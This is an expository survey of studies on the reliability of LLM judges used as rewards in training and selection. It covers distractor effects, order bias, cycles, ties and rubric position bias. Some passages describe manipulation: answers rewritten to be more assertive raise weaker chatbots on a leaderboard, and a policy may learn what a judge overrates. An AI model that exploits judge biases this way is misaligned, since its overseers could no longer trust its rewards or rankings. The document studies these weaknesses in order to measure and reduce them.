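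Judges identified the compliant answer under both pairwise and pointwise grading when the worse answer did not have a confident tone, most easily when that answer broke several rules. Adding the confident tone to the worse answer sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, but pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

Ties can't explain this result, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would never rank the compliant answer first and so would get nothing right. The pointwise judges must have detected the broken rules and kept penalizing them when the tone changed. Rounding also can't explain why the pairwise judge picked a worse answer that the same judge scored lower when grading each answer separately, which supports the side-by-side explanation from the previous section.

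This answers the objection only in part. A broken rule may lower an answer's score by a full point or more, so the test shows that pointwise scores reflect large differences, but not whether they reliably separate two answers half a point apart. In reinforcement learning, rollouts for the same prompt can easily be that close. The test also covers only one distractor, and its criterion suits pointwise grading unusually well because a judge can check paragraphs and keywords without seeing another answer. It may be much harder to score an essay or a piece of advice without something to compare it with.

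### Raising a model's rank by changing its tone

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a developer could exploit distraction to climb a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots with Elo, the chess rating system, which turns wins and losses into one number per player. For the pointwise leaderboard, they counted the higher score in each pair as a win. They then had a GPT-3.5 model make the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, and ranked all six again.

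GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably on the pairwise leaderboard. The low-ranked chatbots on the pointwise leaderboard moved less, but that leaderboard put GPT-4 in the bottom half, below Alpaca-13B, when most people would have expected GPT-4 to come first among the six. The pointwise leaderboard is harder to manipulate but doesn't measure quality very well, and its stability may have the same cause as its poor ranking of the chatbots.

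### Answers designed to mislead

Jeong and colleagues started from answers that already differ in quality, some of them written to fool a judge. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2025. It uses 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better. For ordinary answers, it uses 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench.

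One LLMBar instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnostics, automated trading and more. The second describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its route. People preferred the second because the instruction asked for one example. GPT-3.5 compared the two and chose the list for its breadth.

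The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference. PREPAIR is the researchers' own method, explained below.

| Judge | LLMBar: pointwise | LLMBar: pairwise | LLMBar: PREPAIR | MT-Bench: pointwise | MT-Bench: pairwise | MT-Bench: PREPAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
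| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

All four judges did better with pointwise grading on the misleading answers and with pairwise grading on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5's pairwise accuracy on LLMBar was 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was favoring the misleading answers.

The pointwise advantage on LLMBar shrinks as the judges get stronger, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 1.9 points for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o difference is six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but they report its pairwise accuracy as 48.6% in one place and 61.4% in another. Its pointwise accuracy is 61.4%, so whether it shows a pointwise advantage depends on which pairwise figure is correct.

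Some of the pairwise advantage on MT-Bench comes from ties, because the pointwise judges gave whole-number scores. Jeong and colleagues checked this by using probability-weighted scores on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench. Pairwise grading still did better, by 12.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.6 points for GPT-4o.

Neither dataset resembles the answers a judge grades in training. LLMBar contains answers chosen to fool judges, while MT-Bench contains answers from models that weren't trained on this judge's rewards. Early in training, a policy's answers are more like those in MT-Bench. If the policy learns what the judge overrates, its answers could become more like those in LLMBar, where pairwise comparison did worse.

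### Reasoning about each answer alone

To find out why the comparisons went wrong, Jeong and colleagues had the pairwise judge list each answer's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. Two of the researchers then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chosen it anyway. The figure is approximate because it depends on the two readers' judgment, but it suggests that the errors often arise when the judge weighs the answers against each other rather than when it reads them.

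PREPAIR, short for pointwise reasoning within a pairwise evaluation framework, separates those two steps. The judge first analyses each answer without seeing the other. It then receives both answers and both analyses and picks a winner. For the question about artificial intelligence, the judge noted in its separate analysis of the list that the instruction called for a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

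On LLMBar, the researchers report that PREPAIR improved pairwise accuracy across six judges by an average of 24.48% in relative terms, or about 11 percentage points. Most of the gain came from weaker judges, while GPT-4o gained 0.3 points. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by about three points for GPT-4o-mini and about two and a half for GPT-4, and made little difference for the other two judges.

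In a control condition called PREPAIR*, the judge writes the same kind of separate explanations as in the full method but sees both answers while writing them. GPT-3.5 scored only 37.6% in this condition, against 54.2% with the full method, and GPT-4o-mini scored 68.7%, against 78.1%. For these judges, then, hiding the other answer helped a lot and the format of the explanations helped very little. This is probably the clearest evidence that seeing the answers side by side makes judging worse, since both versions end with a comparison. GPT-4o, however, scored the same with both versions.

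Another remedy, besides hiding the other answer, is to have the judge write its own grading criteria. When GPT-3.5 did this for each instruction before comparing answers, its accuracy on LLMBar rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, almost as high as with PREPAIR. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 58.3%.

PREPAIR needs an extra judge call to analyze each answer, but each analysis can be reused across comparisons. A group of eight rollouts has 28 pairs but needs only eight analyses, so the extra calls add little relative to the comparisons. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests PREPAIR alongside other judging methods.

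At least one study of human raters doesn't support the idea that comparing answers makes people judge more superficially. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) found annotators who rated the denser of two answers higher but preferred the more accurate one when comparing them directly. Reading answers side by side may draw attention to whichever difference stands out most, which is sometimes an error.

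### Planted cues in speech

The closest thing to a 2026 replication is *Louder, Longer, Livelier* by Huo, Mehta and colleagues, who planted cues in audio recordings and tested six judges of speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four judges could both score and compare recordings, one could only score and one could only compare. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted ties as half a win.

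One experiment raised the volume of 80 clips by 6 decibels and changed nothing else. All five pairwise judges favoured the louder clip, 54% to 62% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the strongest preference. Human listeners also favoured it, 61% of the time, although volume isn't evidence of better speech. Volume affected pointwise scores much less. Only UniSRM gave the louder clips significantly higher scores, by 0.09 on a five-point scale.

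SQ-LLM, another judge with a five-point scale, gave every louder clip the same score as the original but preferred the louder clip in 59% of comparisons. Similarly, when the researchers added a second of silence to both ends of a clip, 86% of UniSRM's scores stayed the same and the average moved by 0.01. In comparisons, however, UniSRM preferred the padded clip only 7% of the time.

These are clear examples of the problem raised in the tie objection, because the score doesn't change but the same judge consistently prefers one clip when asked to compare the two. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the coarse scale. They didn't test finer scores from the same judges, so the results would fit equally well if listening to two clips in succession creates the preference.

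In pairwise comparisons, the judges also favoured wordier speech more than people did. In each of 149 pairs, one clip was a wordy sentence and the other was a simplified version with the same meaning. The judges chose the wordier clip 71% of the time on average, while human listeners chose it 55% of the time, which isn't clearly different from chance. Padding the simple clip with silence or repeating its words didn't make it win, so length alone wasn't the cause. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence it changed its rate from 70.1% to 69.5%. Pointwise scores showed no consistent preference for wordier speech.

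Pointwise scores were sometimes less stable than pairwise comparisons. Adding half a second of silence to each end of a recording raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by about 0.6 points out of 10, but in pairwise comparisons it still chose the padded version about half the time. UniSRM scored angry speech lower than neutral speech but showed no significant preference between them in comparisons.

### Length in newer text judges

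Some recent results suggest that length no longer affects text judges' verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench comparisons. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

One of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B, had a length correlation of 0.001. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, on the same benchmark, prolix rewriting flipped 39% of that judge's comparisons. Both results can be right because they measure different things. The prolix rewrites added dense, academic wording as well as extra words. Also, naturally occurring answers differ in more than length, so a correlation across them can hide a preference for length if the longer answers tended to be worse in other ways. Planting the feature avoids that problem. Norman and colleagues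 warn against generalizing beyond their single prompt.

When researchers deliberately add filler to an answer, the effect depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses an index in which positive values mean a preference for the expanded answer. A Llama judge and two others, labelled Pro and Flash, scored between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. Every judge preferred a full answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time. Because judges respond differently to filler, a developer can't predict whether a pairwise reward will push the policy towards longer or shorter answers without testing the judge.

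Planted filler has received less attention in pointwise grading. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) includes a small test on 90 answers, in which judges check one answer at a time against a reference text. Adding a sentence of stylistic filler to the answer changed fewer verdicts than swapping in the wrong reference did. This is only weak evidence that the judges resist filler, since a wrong reference ought to change the verdict.

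### Judges that reason first

Tripathi's and Jeong's studies tested judges from 2024 or earlier, none of which is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Asking an ordinary model to write an explanation first isn't a good substitute. In Jeong and colleagues' main LLMBar results, doing so lowered GPT-4o-mini's pairwise accuracy from 68.0% to 63.0% and GPT-4o's from 85.9% to 83.1%.

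Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested real reasoning with three of the smaller Qwen 3 models, which can run with thinking switched on or off. They planted several kinds of irrelevant material in pairwise prompts and measured consistency, meaning how often the verdict stays the same. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Planted material | Thinking off | Thinking on |
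| --- | --- | --- |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A famous name attached to an answer | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| A demographic identity attached to an answer | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant story about one assistant's volunteer work | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Extra length in the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking helped in every row, but extra length remained the most damaging of these. It is also the only one that changes the answer itself, as the distractors in the Tripathi experiment do. On the hardest chat questions, thinking raised consistency under added length from 59% to 72%, so more than a quarter of those verdicts still changed.

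This makes reasoning a plausible way to reduce distraction in comparisons. It might help pointwise judges just as much, but Jayarao and colleagues didn't test any, so their results don't show which protocol to use. Norman and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they switched off reasoning in the several reasoning models they tested to keep the judges comparable.

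## Tests that reverse the order or look for cycles

Testing for order effects is easier than testing for distractors, because nobody has to alter an answer. The tester shows the judge two answers, then shows them again in reverse order. Order can't affect which answer is better, so a judge that changes its verdict must have been wrong at least once, and the tester can detect this without knowing the right verdict.

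### How often verdicts change

In *Think Before You Score* (2026), Bai, Tang and colleagues ran this swap test on three open models that judge images. The models compared pairs of edited images from MMRB2, a benchmark with known preferences.

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed order | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 51.5% | 54.7% |
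| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 65.8% | 25.5% |

The largest judge changed a quarter of its verdicts when the order was reversed, yet it was equally accurate in both orders. Each changed verdict was right in one order and wrong in the other, and these changes balanced out. Qwen3.5-9B changed more than half of its verdicts, which is more than expected from a judge choosing at random.

The two judges were about equally accurate on the pairs where they gave the same verdict in both orders. A pair whose verdict changed with the order counts as half correct in a judge's average accuracy, so the 8B judge was right in both orders on about 40% of all pairs and the 72B judge on about 53%. For both judges, that is about 71% of the pairs on which they were consistent, so the larger judge was more accurate overall because it was consistent more often.

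For text, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges could declare a tie, so a change from a tie to a preference also counts as a changed verdict. These are nine of the twelve:

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Chose the first answer both times | Chose the second answer both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
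| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.9% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3% | 34.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.8% | 21.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.9% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.8% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.6% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The smallest judges changed more than half of their verdicts, but size doesn't explain all the variation, since the two 70B Llama models differ by almost 16 points. A judge can also be unstable without favouring one position. Qwen3-32B chose the first and second answers about equally often and still changed 32% of its verdicts, mostly between a tie and a preference. All these rates may somewhat understate the instability, because they average over five criteria, including safety. Human annotators called 95% of the pairs a tie on safety, and a judge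 can easily repeat an obvious tie.

The position a judge favours can depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles, with the lengths equalized and no ties allowed. Reversing the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

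Three of these studies tested GPT-4o-mini, and they didn't all find the same preference. It leaned towards the first answer in the test by Mikhailov and colleagues, but towards the second in both of Zarei's layouts. It also strongly favoured the second in *BayesJudge* (2026), another test on summaries. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's order effect with the prompt training will use.

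### Whether close answers cause the changes

A judge with a mild preference for one position should change its verdict mainly when the answers are close in quality. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found roughly this pattern in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They used a leaderboard to group chatbots into four trios with wide or narrow gaps in ability. In three of the trios, the judges GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo were most consistent when comparing the strongest chatbot with the weakest. The exception was the trio in which all three chatbots were close in ability.

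Zarei and colleagues instead measured closeness by how similar the summaries were in meaning. Pairs with changed verdicts had an average similarity of 0.876, negligibly different from the 0.868 for pairs with stable verdicts. But summaries with similar content can differ in quality, and both summaries in every pair covered the same article at the same length. Position may have decided many of the verdicts because little else distinguished the summaries. Rollouts from one policy for one prompt are probably also close, so benchmarks that pair strong models with weak ones may understate how often verdicts would change in training.

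### The arithmetic of a preferred position

The Bradley-Terry formula can include an order effect as one extra term. Let Δ be the first answer's true lead over the second, and b the bonus the judge gives to whichever answer comes first:

P(first wins) = σ(Δ + b)

Suppose one answer is better by 0.4 and the bonus b is 1. Without the bonus, the better answer would win σ(0.4), or about 60% of the time. With the bonus, it wins σ(0.4 + 1) = σ(1.4), or about 80%, when it comes first. When it comes second, it wins σ(0.4 − 1) = σ(−0.6), or about 35%, and the worse answer wins the other 65%.

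Averaging the two probabilities gives (0.80 + 0.35)/2 ≈ 0.58, slightly below the true 0.60. The shortfall grows with the bonus. If b is 3, the average is 0.52, so the two answers look almost equal.

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the bonus completely if the bonus is the same in both. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of σ. For the better answer they are 1.4 when it comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, and the average is exactly 0.4. This method requires the judge's token probabilities and is sensitive to extreme values. A small rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9.

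*BayesJudge* estimates a position term of this kind for each judge from swapped pairs. The estimates are about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative value means the judge favours the second answer. If the last estimate is in log-odds, as b is, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 91% of the time.

Many judges return only a verdict. If such a judge always returns its more probable verdict, reversing the order changes its preferred answer exactly when the gap between the answers is smaller than the position bonus b. Counting each of the two contradictory verdicts as half a win then produces a tie. Reversing the order therefore works much like rounding scores. It hides small real differences and any distractor too weak to overcome the position bonus.

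### One random order or one fixed position

Some training runs have the judge compare each pair only once, in a random order. In the example, if the reward is the judge's probability, the better answer gets 0.80 when it appears first and 0.35 when it appears second, so single rewards vary widely even though the expected reward is still 0.58, the same as with both orders. If the judge instead returns its more probable verdict, the first answer always wins, so the better answer wins half the time and the comparison gives no information about quality.

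The effect also occurs in larger groups. Suppose a judge compares each pair of eight equally good rollouts once, in random order, with b = 1. Each comparison gives 0.73 to the first answer and 0.27 to the second. Averaged over seven comparisons, the rollouts' win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.09 from order alone. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales these differences up to full-sized advantages. Bai and colleagues train with pointwise rewards partly because pairwise comparisons risk giving contradictory rewards for the same pair.

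Random order does less lasting damage than a distractor, however, because the policy can't learn to appear first. The cost is a noisier signal.

A fixed reference answer avoids even that noise if every rollout appears in the same position. Say the reference comes first and the rollouts second, so that each rollout wins with probability σ(Δ − b), where Δ is now its lead over the reference. Three rollouts with leads of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 would fare as follows:

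| Lead over the reference | Reward, b = 0 | Advantage, b = 0 | Reward, b = 1 | Advantage, b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.24 | 0.27 | −1.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | +0.03 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | +1.21 | 0.45 | +1.25 |

The position bonus lowers all three rewards by similar amounts, so subtracting the group mean removes most of the effect. If the rewards were log-odds, subtracting the mean would remove all of it.

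When rewards are win-or-lose and the judge returns its more probable verdict, a rollout must lead by more than 1 to overcome the bonus. None of the three does, so all would lose to the reference, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Without the bonus, the third rollout would have won.

The argument also assumes that the bonus is the same for every rollout. Gondara and colleagues estimated the average bonus by having each judge compare 500 answers with a fixed anchor answer in both orders. On a scale from −2 to +2, DeepSeek favoured the second position by 0.33 and the anchor by 0.52. When comparing the anchor with itself, DeepSeek called a tie 95.8% of the time. Testing a judge on identical answers can therefore make it look almost free of order effects when it isn't.

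### Reducing order effects

Letting the judge declare a tie often fails, on its own, to make its verdicts more consistent when the order is reversed. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to their overall comparisons, the share of changed verdicts rose in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini chose the same position in both orders less often, but on 26% of pairs it called a tie in only one of the two orders. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its rate of changed verdicts rose from 53% to 70%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues also found that allowing ties increased position bias.

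Zarei and colleagues had more success when the judge assessed each criterion separately, wrote an analysis of the summaries first and could declare a tie. Compared with separate criteria alone, this reduced verdict changes between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But much of the consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. The ties may accurately reflect how close the summaries were, but they would leave a policy with few differences to learn from.

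Another approach is to train the judge itself. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *J4R*, used a version of GRPO that treats the two orders of a pair as equivalent starting points. In the 2025 preprint, this improved consistency more than balancing the training data by position or including every pair in both orders.

Training doesn't remove the problem entirely. The best pairwise judge in *J1* (2025) was inconsistent on up to 20% of pairs, while its pointwise counterpart gave tied scores on as few as 9%. Both figures count pairs for which the judge failed to name a stable winner, so the pointwise version did better by that measure.

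### Cycles among three answers

A judge can pass the swap test on every pair and still be intransitive. Tripathi and colleagues looked for cycles in UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with several answers each, and varied the order of the answers to limit position bias. They found cycles in 10.8% of samples with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B. On instruction following alone, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%.

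Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged verdicts over both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three chatbots were far apart in ability and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% regardless of the gaps in ability. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

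An order effect alone can create a cycle. If a judge always picks the first answer, showing it A before B, B before C and C before A produces a cycle. Showing it A before C in the last pair instead produces a consistent ranking that is just as meaningless. A lack of cycles is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

Answer order seems to cause many of the observed cycles, but perhaps not all. Zarei and colleagues counted only trios in which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order was reversed, and at most 1.7% of those contained a cycle. But only 15% to 46% of trios passed this filter, and these were probably the easier ones. Xu, Ruis and colleagues still found some cycles with GPT-4-Turbo after similar filtering. They suggest that the judge's criteria may shift between comparisons of similar answers. For example, it might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity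 and C to A for completeness.

Judging each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with using a single random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which has a much stronger position bias, intransitivity rose slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, so a developer who monitors only one problem could make the other worse.

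### What a cycle does to the reward

A cycle among three answers gives them all the same win rate, as a three-way tie would. In a larger group, a cycle can also reduce or erase the differences in reward between answers that the judge compared correctly. Suppose the true order of four rollouts, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. With correct verdicts, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the judge's only mistake is to prefer D to A, the win rates become 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the advantages are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. The reward no longer separates A from B or C from D, even though the judge compared both pairs correctly.

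Cycles distort rewards more when every response is compared with a single reference. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, using C as the reference rewards B and penalizes A, while using B rewards A and penalizes C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they ranked 20 chatbots by win rate against a fixed opponent, using each chatbot in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots held the same rank in all 20 lists, although the average win rates contained no cycles. Comparing every chatbot with every other brought the ranking closer to human preferences. Rewarding each rollout by its win rate against all the others similarly prevents any single opponent from deciding the reward.

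### Order effects in pointwise grading

Pointwise grading avoids effects from the order of answers, but the judge's prompt may still contain other lists. A rubric often describes each score from 1 to 5, and the judge chooses one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated choosing a score as a multiple-choice question in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* and tested whether the judge favours options in certain positions.

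They tested six open models on four datasets and listed the five scores in ten different orders, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

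Telling the judges to ignore the order barely changed the bias, and writing the rubric as prose instead of a list made it worse. Giving the judges two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. For most judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine, so moving to a finer scale to avoid ties could strengthen it.

When AI judges gave separate scores for several criteria in response to a single prompt, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

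If the judge uses the same rubric, with the scores in the same order, for every rollout, some of this bias should cancel, as it does with a fixed reference. It can't cancel completely, because a preference for the last option changes some scores more than others. If the score of 5 comes last, the preference pushes good answers towards that score and narrows the gaps between them.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested whether order affects which answer ranks first. They ranked four answers per prompt twice, once using scores averaged over the ten rubric orders and once using scores from the usual order repeated ten times. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures probably overstate the effect of position bias, because averaging over different orders also breaks ties between whole-number scores. GPT-OSS-120B had very little position bias, but its top answer changed on 21%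 to 38% of prompts.

Averaging over different rubric orders improved agreement with human ratings, mainly for the most biased judges. Three orders gave about 70% of the improvement that ten did, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. In GRPO, it would make sense to use the same few orders for every rollout in a group, so that subtracting the group mean can still remove any bias the rollouts share.

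## Audits of ties, score scales and the ability to pick the best answer

Swapping the order of two answers can show that a judge gives inconsistent verdicts, but not how often it picks the best answer. Measuring that requires reference labels, which several recent audits have. Most of these audits study best-of-n selection, in which a developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge ranks highest. Like GRPO, this requires the judge to rank answers to a single prompt.

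### Picking the best of four answers

The most detailed of these audits is *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which covers 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which chatbot's answer is better. Each prompt has four ordinary answers, three from Llama-3.3-70B (one with a different system prompt) and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 separately scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset includes a reference score for each.

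Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall figure is higher because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and the judge's scores partly reflect this. Differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose among four answers to the same prompt, made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

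Landesberg measures the quality of the choice by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random picking that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over prompts. Suppose the four answers to a single prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, so a judge can add at most 0.1575. If several answers share the top score, the developer picks one of them at random.

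| Top score goes to | Expected quality | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best answer alone | 0.900 | 100% |
| The best two | 0.800 | 37% |
| The best three | 0.763 | 13% |
| All four | 0.7425 | 0% |
| The second-best alone | 0.700 | −27% |

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for chance. Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 distinct values on its 0–100 scale and gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the judge could sometimes rule out a weak answer, but the final choice was almost always random.

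When Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores by fitting a rising curve from them to the reference scores, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average. Recovery barely changed, because such a curve never changes the order of two answers.

Judges look much better when the test includes easy choices. Including a deliberately bad fifth answer for each prompt raised the correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%. Rollouts in a training group resemble the four ordinary answers, or are even more alike. In a pilot with four samples from a single Llama-3.3-70B policy, GPT-4.1-mini tied 69.4% of pairs and recovered 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, so the exact figure means little, but it is the closest of these tests to a GRPO group.

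The choice of judge matters a great deal too. These results come from a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

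All five judges scored pointwise, and the best recovered almost four times as much as the worst. Switching to a better judge can therefore improve selection about as much as switching protocols.

### Comparing the same answers directly

Landesberg tested whether GPT-5 could tell the tied answers apart by having it compare 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie option. These verdicts were then compared with GPT-5's separate scores for the same pairs.

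| Protocol | Ties | Accuracy when not tied | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

With two answers, compared with a random pick, a right pick gains half the quality gap between them, a wrong pick loses half, and a tie gains nothing. If all gaps were equal, recovery would be the share of right picks minus the share of wrong ones. That gives 0.402 × (0.752 − 0.248), or 20%, for scores and 0.961 × (0.811 − 0.189), or 60%, for comparisons, both close to the measured values. A judge with the accuracy of the scores but as few ties as the comparisons would reach 48%, so ties account for roughly 70% of the difference between the protocols.

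On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference preferred one answer. The pairwise judge chose a winner for 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the quality gap was small to 94.1% when it was large. GPT-5's pairwise choices therefore reflected many quality differences that its scores did not. Both overall rates are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs include a deliberately bad answer.

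A smaller test in the paper's appendix suggests the opposite. The judge either scored four answers separately or compared all six possible pairs, and the developer kept the top answer. Another version used only four of the six comparisons.

| Judge | Prompts | Four scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

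Scoring had higher recovery than comparing for both judges and used fewer tokens. For GPT-4.1-mini, the four scores used about 199,000 tokens over all prompts, and the six comparisons used about 479,000. Landesberg describes the version with four comparisons as using the same number of tokens as scoring. Based on the average number of tokens per comparison, it would use about 319,000, so comparing had lower recovery even with more tokens.

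These samples are small, however. The main result, from 5,000 prompts, has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. If prompts vary as much here, the margin is about 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40. The difference between the protocols is somewhat more certain than these margins imply, because both used the same prompts. Leaving out two comparisons also raised recovery for both judges, which suggests chance played a part. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here but 21.0% in the main test, so something other than the protocol must have changed.

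In another best-of-4 analysis in the paper, comparison achieved 51.3% recovery and scoring achieved 20.7% on 3,741 prompts. But almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. There is strong evidence that comparing two answers reveals differences hidden by ties. It's unclear how much of that advantage remains when a developer combines the comparisons into a ranking of four or more answers, as training on win rates requires.

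### A stronger judge with worse scores

A better judge doesn't always give better scores. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite on LunarLander, a simple control task in which a policy lands a spacecraft. The judges read 2,046 short descriptions of what happened after a given moment in a flight. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked whole groups or compared two at a time, and Yu checked the results against the game's own reward. Ties count as half right:

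| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash was better than Flash-Lite at ranking descriptions but worse at scoring them. Yu attributes this to polarised scores. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, together almost half of the total, whereas only 2.7% of the pairs in its rankings were ties. This may not be the full explanation, because Flash's scores were also slightly less accurate when they did separate two descriptions, at about 61% compared with 63% for Flash-Lite after removing the half credit for ties.

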